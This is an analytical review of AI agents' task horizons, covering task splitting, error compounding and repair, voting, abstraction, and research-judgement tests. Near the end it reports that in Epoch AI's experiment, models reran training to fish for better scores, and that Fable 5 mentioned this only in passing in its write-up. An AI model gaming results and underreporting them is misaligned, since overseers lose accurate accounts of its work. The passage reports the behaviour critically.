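In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR suggests that very long tasks may be easier to split than shorter ones. Cotra's first example, fixing a single failing test, takes one hour and would be hard for several people to share, because each action depends on the exact state of the code. Writing a simple browser game takes about eight hours and has recognisable parts, but they constantly affect one another. A month-long project is easier to divide. For example, different people can build a shop's checkout page and inventory system at the same time. Projects that take years of work nearly always have to be split up.

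Cotra therefore suspects that many projects of several months are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. In the extreme case, an AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some copies would spend their working week dividing up the project, while others carried out the pieces and kept records.

This could make horizons grow much faster even if the underlying abilities improved at the same rate. Suppose that the chain is as long as the whole task up to eight hours, but that beyond this, quadrupling the total work only doubles the chain:

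| Total work | Longest dependent chain |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 32 hours | 16 hours |
| 128 hours | 32 hours |
| 512 hours | 64 hours |
| 2,048 hours (about a year) | 128 hours |

If the longest chain that an AI can handle doubles every four months, the total work it can handle quadruples in the same time, so its measured horizon doubles every two months. If chains never exceed 80 hours, as in Cotra's extreme case, the horizon becomes unlimited once the AI can reliably handle a chain of that length. A sudden rise in the plot could therefore come from the structure of long projects, without any sudden improvement in the AI.

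But splitting a project well is itself hard, and Cotra doubts that the extreme version would fully work. People on a large project benefit from understanding all of it, including things that nobody writes down. Dividing a six-month project precisely enough for people without this understanding to carry it out might take two months. Writing the plan would then be a task of over 300 hours, which an AI limited to 80-hour tasks couldn't do, however many agents were available for the rest.

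Formal mathematics supports this objection, even though it is unusually well suited to splitting. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that long projects fail because statements gradually change, dependencies become tangled, and local repairs damage distant parts of the work. Nie and colleagues found that two formal statements can each be faithful to their own source and still not fit together, because the sources define the same object differently. Sumner had a similar problem when an initial attempt to divide Bun's code into about 100 separately compiled parts left circular dependencies between them. Agents had to reorganise the code before they could fix the rest.

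In the Bun port and the big proofs, people had already done much of the planning. Bun's engineers had divided the old program into files, and mathematicians had divided the proofs into lemmas. A new product or research programme has no existing division to follow, and people may notice an error in a new plan only when they try to combine the finished pieces. So these successes are weak evidence that an AI could divide up an unfamiliar project equally well.

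Still, Cotra thinks splitting might work surprisingly well for many software projects. Agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more documentation and keep far more detailed records than human teams. MirrorCode also suggests that agents can plan a fairly large program when its behaviour is fixed. A jump is therefore most plausible for software with an exact specification and good tests.

A colleague of Cotra's at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need. In the inequality for $T$ above, $W/n$ becomes small when $n$ is large, so the longest chain sets the limit. Team time would therefore come closer to what a horizon is meant to track, although real teams also spend time on meetings and handovers. METR would have to pay whole teams to do the same project, which is much harder to arrange than hiring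 a few baseliners. But if Cotra is right that very few tasks are intrinsically a year long, METR will also have trouble finding year-long tasks that satisfy its rule against splitting.

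## Errors along a chain of steps, and their correction

In a chain of dependent steps, one mistake can spoil everything that comes after it. An agent that copies the wrong sales figures at the start of a job may analyze them without error and still reach the wrong conclusions. How long a chain an AI can complete therefore depends on how often it makes mistakes and how many it corrects in time.

### From step accuracy to task length

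Suppose that an agent makes a mistake at each step with probability $e$, that its mistakes are independent of one another, and that a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes $n$ steps with probability $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to one half and solving for $n$ gives the number of steps it has an even chance of completing:

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-e)} \approx \frac{0.69}{e}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-e)$ is very close to $-e$ when $e$ is small.

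| Accuracy at each step | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 80% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would barely show on a benchmark of single steps, but it doubles the length of the chain a model can complete. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to explain how progress can look slow on short tasks and fast on long ones. For the horizon to keep doubling, the error rate only has to halve each time. Starting from 99%, accuracy rises by half a percentage point, then a quarter, then an eighth, so progress appears to slow when measured on single steps.

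The AI researcher Yann LeCun used the same formula in 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", to argue that language models can never do long tasks. An autoregressive model writes its answer one token at a time. If every token has some chance of taking the answer off course, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that long tasks are impossible. At any fixed error rate, the model will probably fail beyond some task length, but halving the error rate doubles that length, and the formula sets no upper limit on it. The formula also assumes that the error rate is constant and that the model never repairs a mistake, whereas real agents do repair mistakes and their error rates change during a task, sometimes rising.

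### Ord's half-life model

In May 2025, Ord applied the same idea to METR's data, using human time in place of steps. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. If $h$ is its 50% horizon, its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so Ord calls $h$ the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The model doesn't depend on what counts as a step, because an hour of work carries the same risk whether we divide it into six steps or sixty.

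The horizon at any other success rate $p$ follows directly:

$$T_p = h \cdot \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

This makes the 80% horizon 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. A factor of 70 is about six doublings. At one doubling every seven months, agents would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length nearly four years after reaching 50%. At the recent rate of one every 3.6 months, the gap would be less than two years.

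These curves fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic ones, with one adjustable number instead of two, although Ord did not run a formal statistical comparison. Ord took this as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one subtask fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The people METR timed don't follow the model. Their 50% horizon was 1.5 hours, and a half-life of that length predicts success on 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. (Ord's paper mistakenly gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the figure for six-hour tasks, and so understates the gap.) Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The human results also pool people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

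METR's logistic curve for GPT-5 departs from the half-life model in the same direction:

| Human time of task | Multiple of GPT-5's horizon | Half-life model | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 1/16 | 96% | 91% |
| 34 minutes | 1/4 | 84% | 76% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 4 | 6% | 24% |
| 18 hours 16 minutes | 8 | 0.4% | 15% |

On tasks four times as long as its horizon, GPT-5 has a 6% chance of success in the model that assumes a constant risk of failure and a 24% chance in the other model. The suite has few tasks that long, but if the 24% is roughly right, something makes success on very long tasks more likely than a constant risk would imply.

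### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

The risk of failure might fall as an agent gets further into a task. Perhaps the dangerous part is understanding the problem, and an agent that has done so seldom fails later. Hamilton (2026) tested this idea by fitting a Weibull curve, which adds a number $k$ to the half-life model:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

When $k$ is 1, this is the half-life model. The risk falls during the task when $k$ is below 1 and rises when $k$ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every AI, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for people. At $k = 0.6$, an agent has a 20% chance of success on tasks four times as long as its horizon, close to METR's 24%. At $k = 0.37$, people have a 22% chance at eight times their horizon, which fits the human results at 12 hours.

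Hamilton took the lower figure for humans to mean that people correct their errors better. In February 2026, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of constant risk. Newer models had longer horizons but about the same $k$, so both saw a gap between people and AI that was not closing as models improved.

However, a success curve can't show that the risk of failure declines during a task, because tasks of the same length can carry different risks. Suppose that the risk is constant within each task, but half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. Averaging over all the tasks is then enough to make the risk appear to decline. The agent's 50% horizon is three hours, and a single half-life of three hours would give a success rate of 6% on 12-hour tasks. The actual rate is 30%,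 because the agent fails nearly all the tasks with the one-hour half-life but still completes 59% of the others.

Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. Zhao proved that any METR curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon could come from a mixture of tasks with constant risk. GPT-5's curve meets that condition. A mixture is also plausible, since GPT-5 always completes some tasks near its horizon and always fails others.

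Repeated runs can help show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant over time, four runs at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run at a four-hour task. The task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row should then be a quarter of its ordinary horizon. If the risk fell during a task, that length would be even shorter. In METR's data, it is only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, which suggests that the risk rises during a task.

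Zhao doesn't treat this as proof. When Zhao used only the newer suite's tasks with measured human times, the results for all ten leading models were compatible with constant risk. The reasoning also assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, and Zhao's experiments show this can be false. In one, the small model Qwen3-8B worked through a chain of calculations, each using the previous result. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48 steps. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps of a chain when the chain continued to 96.

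So neither Ord's original model nor its replacement can be relied on to describe what happens inside a task. The choice of curve also affects estimates at high reliability. By Ord's account, the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that the two curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit about equally well, so the data don't favour either one.

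### What repair does to the horizon

Suppose that an agent catches and repairs a share $c$ of its mistakes before they do any damage. Only the rest are fatal, so the effective error rate is $e(1-c)$, and

$$n_{50} \approx \frac{0.69}{e\,(1-c)}$$

An agent that is 99% accurate at each step and repairs 90% of its mistakes has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps. Without repair, it would need to be 99.9% accurate to do as well, and at 99% it would complete only a tenth as many steps with the same chance of success. Improvements in repair matter most when repair is already good. Raising the share of mistakes repaired, $c$, from 90% to 95% doubles the length of the chain, while raising it from zero to 5% adds only about 5%.

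Repair usually takes a while, and an error may do damage in the meantime. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with invented rates. An agent has a 3% chance of making an error at each step, and at every later step an unrepaired error has a 5% chance of causing irreversible failure. With no repair, the agent has about a 10% chance of getting through 100 steps without such a failure. If it also has a 25% chance per step of repairing the error, this rises to about 60%. The simple formula gives nearly the same answer. Errors are repaired before they cause failure five times in six, so the effective error rate is 0.5% per step and the chance of getting through 100 steps is 61%.

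A time horizon reflects only the product $e(1-c)$, so horizons can grow because models make fewer mistakes or because they repair more of them. Horizons have grown roughly 72,000-fold since GPT-2. In the half-life model, this means the rate of fatal mistakes per unit of human time has fallen by the same factor, but the figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from repair.

Whether an agent avoids mistakes or repairs them matters to anyone delegating work, because an agent can repair only the mistakes it notices. Suppose that a careful agent makes a mistake at one step in 1,000 and repairs none, while a careless one makes a mistake at one step in 100 but repairs 90% of them. They have the same horizon on programming tasks, where failed tests and error messages reveal many mistakes. On a market report that nobody will check for months, the careless agent may notice and repair only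 30% of its mistakes. The longest chain it can complete half the time then falls from 693 steps to 99, while the careful agent's stays at 693. Kwa and colleagues found that agents struggled more where they had no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information themselves.

To find out why horizons had grown, Kwa and colleagues also compared transcripts of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 by o1, which OpenAI released a year later. In 12 of its failed runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in 2. Faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic accounted for 6 of GPT-4's failures and 7 of o1's. Kwa and colleagues concluded that horizons had grown mainly because models were more reliable, adapted better to mistakes, reasoned better and used tools better.

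This is good evidence that recovery improved, but it doesn't show that recovery mattered more than accuracy. o1 completed the easier tasks, so its failures came from harder ones and aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's. An agent that stops repeating a failed action but then abandons the task has noticed its mistake without correcting it, and o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4.

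### How often agents repair their mistakes

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, marked 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents using computers and websites, and noted which of them the agents resolved without help. Two AI models proposed the markings, and three researchers checked every one. In one case, an agent filling in a flight search clicked the browser's address bar and typed the departure city there. It noticed the mistake one step later and had reopened the airline's page three steps after that.

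On desktop tasks from the original OSWorld benchmark, the results for three models were:

| Model | Runs | Errors per run | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 left a third as many errors unrepaired per run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released seven months earlier. Total errors per run fell by a factor of 1.9, and the share left unrepaired fell by a factor of 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, better repair therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the improvement, and fewer mistakes account for the rest. This suggests that recovery is a large part of progress, but not most of it. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models on short computer tasks, and counting errors per run ignores differences in how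 many steps the models took.

When agents repair an error at all, they usually do so quickly. The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though one took 78. Agents that had repaired one error later repaired 76% of subsequent errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of those of other types. They may have learned from the first repair, or some types of error may be easier to fix.

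Among runs with at least one error, agents completed the task 60% of the time if they repaired every error, 18% if they repaired some, and 21% if they repaired none. Partial repair was no better than none, as expected if a single remaining error can make the task fail. But about a fifth of the runs with unrepaired errors still succeeded, so the simple model's assumption that every error is fatal is too strict.

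Weaker models can be much worse at recovering from errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B recovered from only 18.7% of its erroneous steps on two tests of tool use. The comparison with Duan and colleagues' figures is rough, because the tasks were different and *ReflectPO* used an AI judge to identify errors.

Agents often fail to repair a mistake even when their observations contain evidence of it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited 81 turns for an answer, although two of its observations had shown evidence of the mistake.

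Wang and colleagues then had Claude analyse 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents work together. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistaken belief appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures show that many fatal mistakes were detectable, so $c$ could rise without better information. They don't give an overall repair rate, because the sample excludes runs that succeeded after the agents repaired an otherwise fatal mistake.

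*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that asking a model to check its own work without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve its reasoning and can make it worse. The survey also describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a model with 94% accuracy corrected only 16.7%. The more accurate model's errors were probably harder. Its higher accuracy still mattered far more than its lower correction rate. Ignoring correct answers that a second look might spoil, the weaker model ends with about 25% of its answers wrong and the stronger one with 5%. But the example shows that the error rate $e$ and the correction rate $c$ don't vary independently, and that as mistakes become rarer, those that remain may be harder to notice.

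### Execution when the plan is supplied

A model can fail a long task because it chooses a bad plan, lacks some knowledge, or makes a slip while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues isolated slips by giving models both the knowledge and the plan. All the knowledge was in a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, and the plan was in the words the model received, one per turn. The model looked up each word's number and added it to a running total.

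Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the initial group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models lasted longer, although the smaller ones were also nearly perfect on a single turn. Accuracy at individual turns fell as the task went on, so a constant error rate doesn't explain these results. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline wasn't just earlier errors carried forward.

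To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. When the history contained more errors, these models made more new ones. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. They think it happens because models learn in training to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another. Making the models larger didn't remove the effect.

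For models without reasoning, the outlook is therefore worse than LeCun's formula implies, because one error makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures from three agent benchmarks with more realistic tasks, and judged that 20% to 48% of these failures resembled self-conditioning. Wang and colleagues cite a similar pattern in programming, where GPT-4's code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. These observations are weaker evidence than the experiment, because a difficult task can cause both the first error and later ones.

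Reasoning before answering removed the effect. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason first had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every answer in the history was wrong. Their training may have made them aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. They also worked out each turn without referring to their previous answers.

Telling models to check their earlier totals helped much less. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checking produced so much text that they ran out of context space sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models made arithmetic errors during the checks themselves. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, because the context then contained fewer old errors. Older turns can be dropped in this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from them, but a programmer often needs to know why an earlier attempt failed.

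Sinha and colleagues then asked how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even very large models could do no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120, Grok 4 did 384, Claude Sonnet 4 did 432 and GPT-5 did 2,176. If the error rate is constant, GPT-5's result implies about one uncorrected mistake in 10,000 additions.

This is far better than GPT-5's time horizon suggests. If a person needs ten seconds to look up and add each number, adding 2,176 numbers takes six hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon on METR's tasks was only 25 minutes. Its failures on software work must therefore have come from harder steps, or from choosing the wrong steps, rather than from slips at trivial ones.

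### Later models

Follow-up experiments in late 2026 confirm that what a model has to do at each step matters as much as the number of steps. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that the same Qwen3 models that had failed to keep a running total could maintain a simple counter. At each step, the models only had to read the counter, add one, and write down the result.

Both of Zhao's models reasoned before answering, but they still did worse on the same steps when the task was longer. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result after step 24 and set the remaining 24 steps as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. Restarting from a correct intermediate result can therefore reduce new errors as well as stop old ones from spreading, but someone or something has to verify that result.

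Current frontier models also decline on harder chains. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D scenes in which one event mechanically causes the next. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short chains. The model declined least when run through Codex CLI, a programming scaffold. Claude Fable 5.1's score dropped sharply at around five steps when the model worked on its own, but fell more gradually when it used a similar scaffold, Claude Code. The scaffolds may have helped by letting the models run and repair their code, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

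### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct answer to the compounding argument by reporting an error-free chain of steps far longer than the formula allows. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and each move depends on the position left by the one before. A model that was 99% accurate at each move would have essentially no chance of finishing. The best models of the time, working alone, failed beyond five or six disks.

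Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to a model, which saw only what it needed for that move. They repeated the call until one answer had $k$ more votes than any other, and discarded badly formatted answers, which often accompany other mistakes. If each vote is correct with probability $p$ and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the probability of choosing the right move is

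$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If each vote is right 99% of the time and an answer needs a lead of three votes, about one move in a million goes wrong, and the chance of solving the whole puzzle is 34%. Requiring a lead of four votes raises that chance to 99% and takes about four model calls per move. The system completed all the moves without an error, using relatively small models that didn't reason before answering.

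This result disproves the claim that a language model's errors *must* accumulate until long tasks become impossible. The model still made mistakes, but voting removed them before the next move. An ordinary program can solve the puzzle easily, so the result matters for what it shows about error correction.

Voting works only when the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one and the votes are largely independent. If a model misunderstands a rule, it will make the same mistake in most of its votes, so more votes won't correct it. Majority voting helped only slightly when Sinha and colleagues tried it on their running totals, possibly because every vote came from a model reading the same history, including its errors, whereas Meyerson and colleagues gave each call a fresh context.

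Their method also needs steps small enough that the model gets each one right more often than wrong. For the Towers of Hanoi, the steps are obvious from the rules, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied them in advance. They leave open how an AI could divide a task well into steps on its own.

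## Abstraction and the choice of subgoals

The Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks takes over a million moves, but the whole solution can be described in three steps. The solver moves the top 19 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the 19 disks on top of it. The first and last steps are smaller versions of the same puzzle, and the same rule solves them. Treating a group of steps as a single step in this way is called abstraction. The number of moves stays the same, but the solver doesn't have to think about each one separately.

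### Bundles of steps

Suppose a job has 1,000 elementary steps and a worker handles them in bundles of 20. The result is the same, but the worker makes 50 decisions instead of 1,000. If each decision is right 99% of the time and one mistake spoils the job, bundling raises the chance of success from 0.004% to 61%.

This works only if the bundles are reliable. A programmer who calls a library function to sort a list depends on code that other people have used and corrected for years. If each bundle had its own 2% chance of failing, the chance of success would be only 22%.

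In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon studied how chess players group the pieces they see. A master, a strong amateur and a beginner each looked at a position from a real game for five seconds, then set it up again from memory. On the first try, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the others. Chase and Simon concluded that the master remembered *chunks*, familiar groups of pieces that each take up one place in memory. For example, a master remembers a castled king, its rook and three pawns as one chunk, rather than as five separate pieces as a beginner would.

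Chunks are bundles of things to remember. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh (1999) defined a similar bundle for actions, called an *option*, in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, a paper on reinforcement learning, which trains programs by rewarding good results. An option is a routine with three parts: the situations in which it can start, a rule for what to do at each step, and a condition for stopping. For example, "walk to the door" can start anywhere in a room, has a rule that sets the direction of each step, and stops at the door.

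In one example from Sutton, Precup and Singh, a program plans a route across a grid divided into four rooms. If it considers only single moves, information about the goal's location spreads one square in each round of planning. With options for reaching the doorways, it spreads a whole room per round. But the researchers chose the doorways as subgoals by hand. They showed how a program can learn to reach a given subgoal, and left open where subgoals come from.

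### Human time depends on the available tools

A programmer starting from nothing might need a 40-hour week to write a program that reads printed text in photographs. With a good library for text recognition, the same program might take an hour. If an AI has an even chance of writing it, the AI's horizon is 40 hours by the first timing and one hour by the second, a difference of more than five doublings. Both timings are valid, but each is incomplete without a list of the tools people could use.

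The human time for a task therefore depends on when it was measured. Suppose METR times the text-recognition task before the library exists and lists it at 40 hours. A year later, an AI downloads the new library and finishes the job by calling one function. The AI gets credit for a 40-hour task, although any programmer could now do it in an hour. Timing people again every year would fix this. But if better tools made people twice as fast at everything in a year when the AI's horizon would otherwise have doubled, the measured horizon wouldn't change.

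AI agents are one such tool. Porting Bun by hand would have taken about 6,000 hours, but with the agents that Sumner used, it would take baseliners perhaps a hundred hours.

To measure progress in AI capability, it makes sense to fix the tools people may use when they are timed on the tasks, because otherwise the unit changes along with the capability. An employer deciding what to delegate needs times for workers with today's tools, since such a worker is the alternative to the AI. Because tools change, a single set of human times can't serve both purposes for long.

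### Sudden gains in horizon

An AI that is 99% accurate at each decision and never repairs a mistake has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task if each decision covers one elementary step. If it learns to cover 20 steps reliably with each decision, it has the same chance of completing a 1,380-step task with the same error rate per decision. This increase in task length equals 4.3 doublings, which take about 16 months on the recent trend.

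But a new abstraction rarely covers a whole job. If a share $f$ of the steps can go into bundles of size $m$, a task of $n$ elementary steps requires

$$n\left(1 - f + \frac{f}{m}\right)$$

decisions. With bundles of 20 that cover half of the steps, a 1,000-step task still requires 525 decisions, so the horizon doesn't quite double. If they cover 90%, it grows about sevenfold. The steps outside the bundles soon become the limit, however large the bundles are.

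METR's suite also contains dozens of task families, and a bundle for reading audio files doesn't help with a cryptography task. So a sudden jump in the overall horizon would require an abstraction that helps with almost all of them. Writing a program instead of doing a repetitive job by hand is one example, and keeping an automatic test for each finished part may be another. A model that picks up such a habit could have a much longer horizon than its predecessor without doing better on any test of single steps.

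### Carrying out subgoals and finding them

A good bundle helps only someone who knows when to use it. A programmer with an excellent library for text recognition still has to realise that the job requires text recognition. The experiments by Sinha and colleagues removed this problem by supplying the whole plan. METR's tasks don't supply a plan, but their instructions and automatic scores settle much of what the job requires in advance.

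One of METR's tasks, the classification of recorded macaque calls, takes a person six hours. GPT-5.2 succeeded on every run, according to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, although it succeeded only a quarter of the time at a three-minute task about finding the tallest building. The table compares a typical test task of this kind with what an agent might face if a biologist simply handed over the recordings and asked it to find something interesting. (The details are invented.)

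| What someone has to settle | Test task | Recordings alone |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Which category does each call belong to? | The agent has to find one worth answering |
| The categories | The instructions list them | The agent has to work them out from the sounds |
| The data | A folder of labelled recordings | The agent has to judge which recordings are usable |
| Whether a change helped | Accuracy on labelled recordings goes up or down | The agent has to design a test |
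| When to stop | Accuracy passes a set threshold | The agent has to decide when the evidence is good enough |

In the test task, the agent still has to choose a type of classifier, train it, and deal with errors. These are subgoals, but the agent can try several classifiers and keep the one that scores best. If the biologist keeps the instructions but removes the labels and the score, the agent has to listen for differences between calls and decide which ones matter. If the biologist also removes the instructions, training a classifier may be a small step in the project, or no part of it.

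Mistakes also become harder to notice. The agent might sort the calls into two groups and conclude that the macaques have two kinds of alarm. If the groups differ only because the calls were recorded on two different microphones, that conclusion would be unfounded even if the agent made no errors in any later step.

METR takes care to give agents the context they need. For a test on issues from open-source projects, METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that staff read all the issues and judged that an agent could solve them without private knowledge. This is good practice, since a model shouldn't fail because a question is badly written. But it means the success rates apply to work that someone has already defined clearly.

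Research has well-defined parts too, and AI does very well at them. In one competition, entrants train a network to 94% accuracy on a standard set of images as fast as possible on a single graphics processor. An agent can score every idea it tries by the training time. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 is the state of the art. METR uses a similar contest, a restricted version of a race to train a small language model. Mainly because of strong results in this contest, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can check, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

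METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that every public model METR had tested had failed. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, the same model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

### METR's judgement tasks

For their November 2026 report, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, which is close to METR's own work, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers rated the designs. A good design needs a question worth asking and a way to tell success from failure, and no program can score the result. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed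 tests useful.

The designs are getting better, however. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar," compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. A design can evidently clear the bar without being one that METR would want to use.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), which it lists among its September tests of Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). The dataset contains 951 critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory, politics and other subjects. Each critique is rated from 0 to 1 on qualities such as how central the claim it attacks is to the position and how well the attack succeeds. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues reasoned that people can often agree on whether an objection is good even when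 they can't agree on the answer to the question.

One position in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the first premise only describes what someone believes. The moral claim comes from the second premise, which implies that all her moral beliefs are true. Three human raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

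Cooper and colleagues also measured how often models put two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, counting larger mistakes more heavily. Random guessing had an average error of 0.173, and GPT-5, the best model in their 2025 ranking, had 0.080. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, both within the margin of error. Their best guess is that models learn to reason mainly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and that this training doesn't carry over to philosophy.

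Rating a short critique takes a person about 5 to 15 minutes, so these tasks aren't long. They are a flawed measure of ability because the correct answers are people's opinions. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and a model that disagrees with Cooper loses points even where Cooper is mistaken. The raters reduced this problem by discussing their largest disagreements, but some subjectivity remains. Scoring an argument also differs from choosing a subgoal, although both require recognising a good idea without being able to test it.

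### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a new way of training AI (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method and asked each to develop a better one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method, invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

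The final goal had a numerical score, but the models themselves had to think of an idea, design experiments to test it, and decide from the results whether to continue. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Its method also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar running times. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

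Both models then made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. A score is therefore less useful when the agent can raise it without making progress, and a person still has to check what the agent did.

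Newer models' training data probably covered SDPO, so they didn't have to invent it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the method, but fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments with negative results. Epoch AI concluded that coming up with ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

But Fable 5.1's failure was partly a bad decision about what to do next, not just poor execution. It had a method that works and dropped it because of early results. Even a model that knows the main idea has to choose many smaller subgoals, such as which setting to change after a failed experiment.

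The comparison also favors people, because SDPO worked well enough to publish, while many researchers spend months on ideas that fail. Epoch AI's figures compare the models with a human success, so they don't show how often a skilled person with the same resources would do better than the models. METR's human times have a similar flaw because they leave out failed attempts.

### Open-ended research questions

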